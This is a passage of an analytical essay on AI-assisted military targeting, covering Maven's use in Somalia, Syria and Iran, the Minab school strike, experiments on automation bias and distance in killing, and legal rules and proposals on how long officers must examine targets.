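Shabibi's before-and-after design can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of these changes, as The Intercept's version of the article acknowledges. But holding the number of strikes constant could hide part of Maven's effect. If the software found targets that analysts would have missed, some of the extra strikes, and the deaths they caused, happened because of it.

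To settle the matter, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with other strikes conducted under the same rules. They would also need to be sure who carried out each strike. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries' forces operate in Somalia, and that anyone using Airwars' data may attribute another country's strike to the United States.

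The American military may not have records of which strikes used Maven. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify them. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes the technology officer had meant.

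The figures do support Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm to civilians in Somalia. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes contains no data.

Even if the Somalia figures are accurate, they are of little use for studying recognition, because they don't include how long anyone watched the people who died. The strikes before Maven could have followed weeks of observation or a few minutes.

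### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound in the Syrian village of Barisha, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. Three farm workers were driving through the village after a day at an olive press. One of them, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, told NPR that they had bought coffee and pumpkin seeds on the road and were having fun.

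Most of the American cameras were pointed at the compound, about 300 metres away. Maven detected the van, which the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the Pentagon's report, an aircraft fired warning shots about 50 feet in front of the van and attacked when it kept going. NPR (2023) found that the warning left hardly any time to respond before the attack. A van travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 50 feet in just over a second.

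Barakat's two friends died, and he lost an arm. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent", NPR reported. In its first review, the military agreed and concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians, according to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation, but Shabibi writes that it never released the results.

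The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road that night, and people decided what it was doing there. Without Maven, the van might have passed unnoticed and the three men might have got home. But an unnoticed van might also have carried fighters to the American troops, a danger that a commander has to consider during a raid.

The Barisha case shows how software can find a person faster than anyone can identify him. An army used to notice only as many people as its staff could watch, so when it noticed someone, an analyst was usually already looking at him. At Barisha the analysts were busy watching the compound when Maven alerted them to a van they knew nothing about. Nobody had followed its driver for a day, or even from one end of the village to the other.

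Watching the van for longer might not have saved the men. The crew at Uruzgan followed three vehicles for hours and still believed the passengers were attackers, and the commander at Barisha had a better reason to be afraid than that crew did. The case also differs from list review because the van was never on a list for an officer to check. It arrived unexpectedly during a firefight, and soldiers were misjudging such arrivals long before they had software to point them out.

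### A thousand targets in a day

Maven's largest known use began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times as many as was possible before the system existed.

A thousand targets in a day is an average of one strike every 86 seconds. That interval does not show how long anyone spent checking a target, because many officers can check different targets at once. A hundred officers with ten targets each could have spent 48 minutes on every target in a single eight-hour shift. They could also have checked targets months earlier, since Central Command reviewed targets before the war and air bases and naval headquarters do not move.

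The later pace may depend more on Maven, because planners would have used up much of the prepared list and had to find new targets during the war. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published Probasco's study, quotes the campaign's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that people would always make the final decision, but that AI could turn work that once took hours or days into seconds. He did not say how long people took to decide.

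Reports differ on how much of the list the software made. Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it. The wording matters more because it is unclear how many of these suggestions officers rejected.

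### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 a.m., around an hour into the war, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites the provincial governor for the time.

Sources differ on the number of dead. According to The New York Times, Iranian officials said at least 175 people died, most of them children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168, of whom more than 100 were under 12. Klare gives more than 170. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says an estimated 120 children died. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article based on a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 dead, including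 at least 123 children, and says that two missiles struck the school and its grounds.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. It had once been part of the base but was walled off between 2013 and 2016. The walls were blue and pink, and satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that the watchtowers were gone, the building had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt.

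American records still listed the building as a military target. People who told The New York Times about the preliminary findings said the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed this label to Central Command, whose officers used the outdated data to create the coordinates. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against newer imagery, and the investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

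At least one analyst had noticed the change. The Decoder reports that the analyst recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, although the press often describes it as an ignored warning. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years late. Reviewers looked at the building several times after the analyst's note without correcting the entry, and they had less excuse than the commanders.

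American practice also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command did it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

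### Whether software was at fault

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called a common human error. Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Klare, however, writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, and attributes this account to Central Command's preliminary assessment.

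By September, accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry gave AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, which relied on officials familiar with the findings. They described outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan's summary adds staff cuts, including at the office responsible for protecting civilians. Its headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", goes further than its text, which lists AI as one of several causes.

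Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon could confirm or refute this by publishing its inquiry, but it had not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Associated Press (2026) quotes an American official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. For now, the public has to rely on anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame or defend the software.

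These accounts may be compatible. The false entry was older than the war and probably didn't come from AI. Software that takes its information from a database will repeat the database's mistakes, so Palantir could be right that its product worked as designed. Even if it did, officers could have shown automation bias by relying on it too much, for example by assuming that someone had checked a target because it appeared on the screen.

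This kind of error can also happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin".

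Speed may have reduced the chance of catching the error. A planner with several hundred targets might not compare each with a recent photograph, as a planner with 20 might do out of habit. This is only a guess about Minab, because nobody has published how long an officer spent on that entry. Lack of time cannot have been the only problem, since the building had been on record as a target for years and had gone through several reviews.

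### What live observation of the school would have shown

The Minab strike is often cited alongside Lavender, but Central Command had picked a building to hit, not a person to kill. It sent cruise missiles to the building's coordinates, as it might have done in 1991, and no crew was supposed to know who was inside. The strike is strong evidence of a failure to verify a target, but we can learn very little from it about whether an officer who reviews a named man's file regards him as a person.

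The two matters are connected in one respect. An officer who learned that the building was a school would immediately have had reason to think about the children there, even without knowing any of them. Seeing people's lives in this general way requires only one fact, and the false entry hid that fact from everyone who relied on it.

A drone over Minab at the start or end of a school day would have shown scores of small children at the gates. A crew could have seen them without watching for weeks or knowing any particular child's routine. The children would have been harder to explain away than the one or two beside an SUV in Uruzgan, although a crew that believed it was watching a naval base might have tried.

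The timing of the observation would have mattered, because the pupils may well have been in their classrooms at 10:45, and a drone that arrived five minutes earlier could have shown an empty yard and a roof. The painted sports field and the separate entrances were there all day, so one recent photograph could have been more useful for this target than a short period of live video.

Keeping a drone there would also have been difficult. Iran had air defences, and a Reaper circling a naval base before the war might have been shot down or given the attack away. Satellites don't carry those risks, and one photographed the site about 15 minutes before the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It is not known whether anyone in the American military looked at that picture in time. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it,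 and that they needed to compare old and new images to see the walls and the separate entrance. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

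## Experiments on machine advice, distance and short decision times

Outsiders seldom learn how long an officer looked at a target before a real strike or what else the officer knew. Experimenters can control both. They have mostly studied whether people follow a machine's bad advice and whether distance makes killing easier. Neither question is quite about recognition, but the advice experiments help show whether reviewers judge individuals correctly, and the distance experiments help show whether killers feel anything about their victims.

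### Advice about things people could see

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy acted as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached the team or walked past it. The trainees aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot, under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

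The labels made no significant difference to how often trainees decided correctly. In one set of clips, what the stranger carried mattered far more. If the published model is an ordinary logit model, its coefficients imply that trainees were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. That means they shot about 71% of the people with cameras, and about 86% when the picture was less sharp. Most trainees fired at an unarmed person even though they could see the person for up to 20 seconds, sometimes with a correct label on the screen.

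In the other set of clips, trainees were right about 95% of the time when the picture was sharp, so correct labels could not have helped much. They did better when the stranger was a man. They may have hesitated to shoot armed women or shot women holding phones, but the model does not distinguish between these errors.

With only 81 trainees, the study could have missed a modest effect. The estimated effect of correct labels in the sharp camera-and-rifle clips is zero, but the margin of error runs from about two thirds to one and a half times the average odds of a correct decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees ignored the labels because they had been warned in the instructions that the labels could be wrong, or because people trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool.

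Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer. The opinion was wrong about half the time. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

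Cadets changed 6.5% of their answers and the public changed 11.6%. The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but on either set of figures the cadets changed their answers much less often. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was still under way. It made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was a human or a machine.

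The accuracy results cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could find the right answer by looking carefully at the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust, and conclude that it is much more common than automation bias.

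The 45% is probably far too high. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds in total, and the adviser was an AI in about 44% of rounds, so about 520 of the easier rounds would have had an AI adviser. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so most of the apparent rejections may be of this kind.

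For the same reason, 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people gave in to bad advice. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Those trials still include people who had already chosen the wrong answer, so the advice agreed with them. If both groups were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, where the public got 52% right, then when wrong advice contradicted a correct answer, cadets gave in about one time in nine and the public about one time in three.

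The paper suggests that West Point's training explains the cadets' resistance, but it did not compare them with cadets who lacked that training. The cadets also knew more about AI and were much better at the task, at which the public did barely better than chance. The difference in resistance remained after the researchers adjusted for both. But the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar, and the public sample came from nine countries.

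That sample is part of a larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, who changed their answers 23% of the time. The predicted rate of switching on AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little, and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short course on AI could make reviewers trust its advice more, and a longer one could make them trust it less, although the survey compared different people and didn't train anyone.

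### Advice that people could not check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people gave in much more often. The participants were 135 students in a laboratory and 423 adults online. They saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each photograph showing whether the people there were enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

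When the robot disagreed, students reversed their answer 58% of the time and online participants 67% of the time. They reversed the decision to kill about as often. In these trials, students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54% and online participants' from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. If the online participants had reversed every answer, their accuracy would have fallen to 35%.

The participants took the task seriously. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and people who had first answered "civilians" were less willing to reverse their answer than people who had first answered "enemies". So the thought of killing civilians had some influence even though nobody appeared on the screen, but much less than the robot had.

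The robot's appearance mattered little. A lifelike humanoid persuaded online participants 68% of the time, compared with 65% for a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. This is relevant to list review, where the machine's advice may be only a score beside a name.

Participants could look at the final photograph for as long as they liked, but this did not help because the symbol had disappeared. Similarly, looking longer does not help a reviewer who has only a name and a score.

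Holbrook and colleagues did not try to copy real targeting procedures, and their participants were not soldiers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Schneier (2026) highlights in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. In two experiments, it found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

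This result is hard to reconcile with what the Israeli officer B. told Abraham about approving targets. But B. was under pressure from his superiors, whereas an experiment can show what military personnel do when they are free to choose. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if the rules tell staff to trust software more than it deserves, the fault lies with the organisation and not with a bias in the person using it.

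Distrust of correct machine advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Whether seeing for oneself protects people from bad advice

These results suggest that reviewers defer to a machine unless they can see the target for themselves. If so, a few seconds of live video could prevent more errors than a long look at a score.

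| Study | What people saw | Machine's advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobos and colleagues | A person, for up to about 20 seconds | Labels on the screen | No significant effect on accuracy |
| Kahn and colleagues | A partly hidden aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds | A verdict after the first answer | Cadets changed 6.5% of answers and the public 11.6%, counting human advice too |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Symbols on photographs of buildings, for 0.65 seconds each | A verdict after the first answer | People reversed 58% and 67% of answers that the robot contradicted |

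The pattern fits, but it comes partly from how the researchers counted. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot disagreed, whereas the West Point figures include cases where the adviser agreed, leaving nothing to change. On the estimate above, the young public gave in to about a third of wrong contradictions, so the studies still differ, but by less than it first appears.

The studies also differ in many other ways. The Australians were trainee officers, while the robot's participants were students and members of the public. A label names an object and leaves the decision to the viewer, but the robot said whether to kill and then invited participants to reconsider, which many people would take as a hint that they were wrong. The robot's task was designed to leave people unsure. The warning that the machine could be wrong can't explain the difference by itself, because the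 robot also said it was fallible and participants still followed its advice.

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, but their results are mixed. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people were about three percentage points more likely to change their answer in harder rounds. That supports the idea, but the effect is small, and the harder rounds could involve both less time and less visible aircraft. The Australian study counts against the idea. When the image was less sharp, trainees shot even more of the people with cameras, so they clearly needed help, yet the labels still made no significant difference.

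*Black Box Warfare* may be another counterexample. If its participants resisted the software while looking at data about a target rather than the target himself, then people can distrust a machine's assessment of someone without seeing him.

People's confidence explains the results better than whether they could see the target. Those who stood by their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who gave in. If so, seeing the target would protect people from bad advice only by making them more confident, and confident people can still be wrong. The trainees who shot people holding cameras relied on their own eyes, as did the Predator crew at Uruzgan. A live picture might therefore make reviewers more independent of the software without making them more accurate.

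List review also reverses the order of events in most of these experiments. The students and cadets decided for themselves before they got any advice, but a reviewer sees a name because the machine has already picked it. He may never form a view of his own that the machine could change. The machines in these experiments were also wrong about half the time, while Lavender was reportedly wrong about one time in ten. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. These experiments may therefore underestimate how readily officers accept the mistakes of a fairly accurate machine.

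### Distance and killing

Experiments on distance cannot ethically use human victims, so the psychologist Abraham Rutchick used ladybirds. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) reports that he chose them "because everyone likes ladybugs". He asked students to test a machine that supposedly ground up the insects. They had to kill at least two and could kill up to ten. The machine was fake, and no insects died.

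Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports 317 participants. Some sat two feet from the machine, and the rest worked it from another room over a video link. The remote students killed more ladybirds, but it made little difference whether they believed the machine was fairly near or on the other side of the country. If the same is true of killing people, moving a drone crew from a base in Afghanistan to one in Nevada would not make killing any easier for them.

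*Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiment, with less clear results. It analysed data from 205 students who believed they were killing real insects. Remote students killed an average of 4.96 ladybirds beyond the required two, and students in the same room killed 4.37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Remote students felt less bad about the killing, scoring 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 5.91 for those in the room. In Rutchick's first study, distance had affected the killing but not how people felt about it.

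Katz and colleagues argue that distance makes people feel less bad about killing, which leads them to kill more. Students who reported feeling less bad did kill more ladybirds, but they rated their feelings only afterwards. By then, a student who had killed ten had a reason to decide that it wasn't so bad.

Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016), in *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, also found that distance had an effect on the mind but not on behaviour. They recorded the brain activity of 30 people who saw computer-generated soldiers and civilians for one second at a time, either from about two metres away or from above. Half had to shoot the soldiers and half only had to spot them. Among the shooters, the recordings suggested more attention and arousal at close range. But they shot no faster or slower from above, and made no more mistakes. The researchers' main brain measure of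 conflict did not show the pattern they had predicted for shooting.

These experiments give modest support to the idea of a moral buffer, since distance seems to dull what people feel. They provide little evidence about how a drone crew differs from a list reviewer. Rutchick's remote students watched the ladybirds they were killing on a screen, as drone crews watch their targets, and no group had to kill without a picture. The students also couldn't get to know a ladybird the way a crew might get to know a person. Katz and colleagues suggest that a remote operator may come to see an enemy differently after watching his relationships and routines for a long time, but they write that we don't yet know how such judgements interact with distance.

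### What people know about the victim

Two studies changed what participants knew about the person who might die. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky* (2021), Christen, Narvaez and colleagues put 172 students and 75 US Air Force Academy cadets in a drone simulator. In the military version, the participant's missile was already flying towards five suspected terrorists when a message said that they were friendly soldiers. The participant had ten seconds to redirect the missile, killing one other person instead. That person was a peer in one mission, a commander in another and a family member in a third.

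Participants became less willing to sacrifice the one person the more that person mattered to them, especially in the military version. Ten seconds was evidently enough for them to take a particular person's life into account, if they already had a reason to care about it. But having a relationship with someone is very different from learning about a stranger on video, as a crew does. The missions also came in a fixed order, with the family member last, so some participants may simply have grown tired of redirecting missiles.

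Danielson (2024) asked participants whether a bombing that would also kill a bystander was acceptable. More than twice as many endorsed it when they did not know who the bystander was as when they knew the bystander was an innocent civilian. The pattern was similar for a fictional war. People seem to assume that an unidentified bystander is guilty.

Reviewers may make the same assumption about a person on a machine-made list, since being listed already suggests guilt. Danielson's result also shows how much one line in a file could help a reviewer. But people who read the word "civilian" learn that someone is innocent as well as human, so the experiment cannot show whether they would spare a fighter because they knew something about his life.

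### An experiment that would test recognition

No published experiment appears to vary how long people watch someone, or how much of his life they see, and then measure whether they are willing to strike him. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, notes that most earlier work used short interactions and dilemmas with only two options. Such designs leave out the slow build-up of familiarity and the option to wait, both of which drone crews have described.

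A better experiment would have to separate viewing time from personal detail, because watching a target for longer usually also reveals more personal detail. Researchers could film an actor and show each officer one of four versions of the film.

| | Little of his life visible | His family life visible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | He walks to a parked car | He lifts a child out of the car |
| Two hours | The car and a closed gate, which he passes now and then | A morning at home with his children |

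Officers in all four groups would then read the same file of evidence on whether the man is a fighter, and would approve the strike, reject it or ask for another check. The scenes must give no clue to whether he is a fighter. The strike must take place later, when he is alone, because otherwise officers might hold back only to protect the child. A fifth group would get the file with no video, which is closest to reviewing a list. Half of each group would also see a machine's recommendation.

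The researchers would need to include fighters as well as civilians whom the software had listed by mistake. Suppose that officers who see only the file approve strikes on 90 of 100 fighters and 40 of 100 civilians. After watching the video, they approve strikes on only 25 of the civilians. If they still approve strikes on 90 fighters, they have become better at telling fighters from civilians. If they approve strikes on 80, they are about as good at it as before but more reluctant to kill anyone. Counting only the civilians they spare would not distinguish these two results.

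Reluctance could still come from doubt about the evidence, so in some cases the researchers should tell officers that the man is certainly a fighter and that the strike is lawful. An officer who still hesitates more after seeing the man with his children is probably treating his life as a reason against killing him. Hesitating should also carry a risk, such as giving the man a chance to escape, because a delay without consequences shows very little.

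This study would be large but feasible. To detect a fall in approvals from 90% to 80% between two groups, researchers would need about 200 officers in each, if each officer made one decision. The four video groups would then need 800 officers, and the five groups 1,000. *Black Box Warfare* recruited twice that many people, though persuading officers to watch a closed gate for two hours is harder. Testing whether the machine's recommendation changes the effect of the video would take more officers.

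If 20 seconds with the child changed decisions as much as two hours did, the length of a check matters only because an officer may see more in a longer one. If two hours of the closed gate also made officers more reluctant, time itself has an effect, perhaps because it lets doubts surface. If none of the videos changed decisions about certain fighters, the empathy that drone crews describe may be sincere but have little influence on whom they kill.

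The officers would know that nobody was going to die, and two hours of watching is much less than six weeks. Researchers could get closer to real conditions during military exercises by having some drone crews follow a role-player for several days while others took over just before the simulated strike. Both groups would have the same evidence and orders, but only the first would know the man's routine.

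## Rules and proposals on how long a target must be examined

Commanders in war decide how long an officer may look at a target, as researchers do in an experiment, but commanders must act within the limits of law and policy. Those limits mostly concern how sure an attacker must be, and rarely how long anyone must look.

### The duty to verify

The main legal rule is in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

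How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances. A soldier under fire may have two seconds to identify a gunman, while a planning staff may have months to study a building. A 20-second check could therefore be lawful in one case and unlawful in another. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. On this view, lack of time would be a poor defence for attacking an unchecked target on the first day of the Iran war, because the attackers chose the date. It would be a better defence for an officer who has to stop a rocket launcher before it fires.

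In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) fear that the legal standard will drift. The standard is what a reasonable commander would have done, so if armies get used to approving targets in seconds, that may come to seem reasonable. They defend "friction", the pauses in which people can check facts, have doubts and think about the law.

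Attackers must also treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about him. The protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, so it is unclear whether a score from a system that is wrong one time in ten is enough to act on. Reading the file could resolve the doubt either way, which is a good legal argument for a longer check. But once an officer has solid grounds to think a man is a fighter, Article 57 doesn't require anyone to consider sparing him.

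### Near certainty

American policy was stricter than the law for strikes outside active war zones, in countries such as Yemen. In May 2013 President Barack Obama issued guidance that normally allowed a strike only if officials were nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. They also had to conclude that capturing him was not feasible. This condition came closest to making officials weigh the target's own life, although they also preferred capture because they could question prisoners.

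Reaching near certainty takes time because a crew can't rule out a child in a house without watching who goes in and out. The leaked slides from 2013 confirm that the near-certainty rule added to the surveillance work.

President Donald Trump replaced the guidance in 2017. His rules kept near certainty as the default but allowed exceptions, and some country plans required near certainty only for women and children, with "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. The lower standard for men saves a lot of watching time, because a crew can often spot a child quickly but may need days to tell a male farmer from a male fighter. President Joe Biden tightened the rules in 2022, and Trump rescinded Biden's version in 2025. Strikes in Somalia more than doubled in 2017, the year Trump exempted parts of the country from the stricter standard. Nobody has published how long crews watched before and after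 that change.

Rules only partly explain why crews watched targets for so long. The 600-hour search for al-Zarqawi ended in 2006, seven years before Obama's guidance, and British crews watched men for weeks in Afghanistan, where the guidance did not apply. The British crews did so because their targets hid among civilians and because nobody there could easily shoot down a Reaper. Talon Anvil also had drones, but its rules were looser, and its members often struck quickly.

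The standard did not guarantee accuracy either. In January 2015 an American drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, the aid workers Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign of civilians there.

### Rules about the age of a check

Neither Article 57 nor Obama's guidance sets a minimum time for examining a target or requires live video. No published rule appears to do either, though secret rules of engagement may be stricter.

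Some rules limit how old a check may be. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a documentary that staff were supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. Even on that schedule, a building that became a school the day after a review could have stayed on record as military for up to five years. The analyst said staff fell well behind and had never finished developing most of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets on file in Iran.

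A later check should catch such errors. Military experts told Semafor that reviewers would normally look over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a computer comparison of satellite images. This practice ensures that somebody has looked at the target recently, though perhaps only for a few seconds.

### Central Command's changes after Minab

US Central Command changed how it checks targets after the strike on the school in Minab, according to a Bloomberg report that The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarised in September 2026. The command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more public information about civilian activity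 nearby, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets.

These changes suit the error well, since the old record did not match recent images of the school. But Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases, so a false entry that an analyst rejects today may still be there for the next planner. Officers may also start to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound, which would be a new instance of automation bias. The summary gives no figures on how many errors the new checks have caught.

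*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

### Accuracy without recognition

If Central Command's new checks work, they could save a school full of children without recognition playing any part, since no officer would need to have pictured a child. That would be an excellent result.

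The same is true of lists of people. Suppose engineers halved Lavender's errors by training it to detect when a man had given his phone to his son. Fewer sons would die, but an officer who spent 20 seconds on each entry would see only what he saw before. A list without mistakes would give him even less reason to look at the people on it. Conversely, an officer could watch a man play with his children, see him as a person, and still be wrong about whether he was a fighter.

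Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that such software merely assists people. They examine the reported Israeli systems and argue that software now helps to identify, select and nominate targets, which can displace meaningful human involvement in legally important decisions. Blanchard and Bruun, who compared decision-support systems with autonomous weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), conclude that safeguards must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. This is a good test of accuracy, because an officer who can't reject a bad entry can't prevent a mistake, but it doesn't show whether he thinks of the man on the list as a particular person.

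### Longer reviews, or fewer of them

A minimum review time would require fewer officers than one might expect. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of a recent campaign. Reviewing each target for half an hour would take 2,500 hours, which about 78 officers could complete in those four days by working eight hours a day. A military that can attack 5,000 targets in four days can probably find that many officers, although Shanahan's trouble recruiting targeting staff suggests that it may have to train them first.

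A minimum time guarantees only that a file stays open for that long. An officer who has nothing to read except a score will learn no more in 30 minutes than in 20 seconds. Even with plenty of evidence, people can spend the extra time confirming a mistake, as happened at Uruzgan. A minimum would improve accuracy only if the officer could also see the raw intelligence and had some reason to look for evidence against the strike. It would do little for recognition unless the file contained something about the target's life.

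A cap on approvals deals better with the pressure to hurry. A cap of sixteen in an eight-hour shift works out at half an hour each, but an officer who finishes early can't use the spare time to approve more. If rejections don't count towards the cap, he also has a reason to save his approvals for the strongest cases. The cap has to be low, however, because even a cap of 60 would not have limited B., the Israeli officer who did dozens of checks a day.

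Human Rights Watch wants armies to keep the speed and scale of these systems within "the cognitive capacities of users". Capping the number of targets each reviewer checks in a given period would be one way to do this. A cap might also help recognition a little by making the work less routine. A commander could get round it by adding reviewers, but not by making the existing ones work faster.

### Live video before approval

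Requiring the approving officer to see live video is the proposal most likely to help him recognise the target. The Ukrainian pilot who avoided looking at soldiers' faces evidently thought a glimpse could be enough for recognition. At present, an officer may approve a strike on a man he never sees, while the drone crew who do see the man had no part in choosing him. Live video would give the officer, who can stop the strike, some of what the crew learn from seeing the target.

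The effect on accuracy is less certain. A few minutes of video could show that a supposed barracks is full of children, or that a family has moved out. It usually can't show whether a man in civilian clothes commands a rocket squad, and it may make an officer more confident without making his judgment more accurate. Video also doesn't show people under a roof, as the deaths of Weinstein and Lo Porto demonstrated.

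Recording ten minutes of video for each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or a full day for seven drones flying around the clock, not counting travel between targets. That is feasible over Gaza but perhaps not over a country with working air defences. Some buildings, such as radar stations in the desert, hardly need to be watched. The rule would make most sense for attacks on named people and on buildings where people live.

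An officer who observes people may still give their lives no weight. The Israeli officer who could hear families at home approved the strikes anyway.

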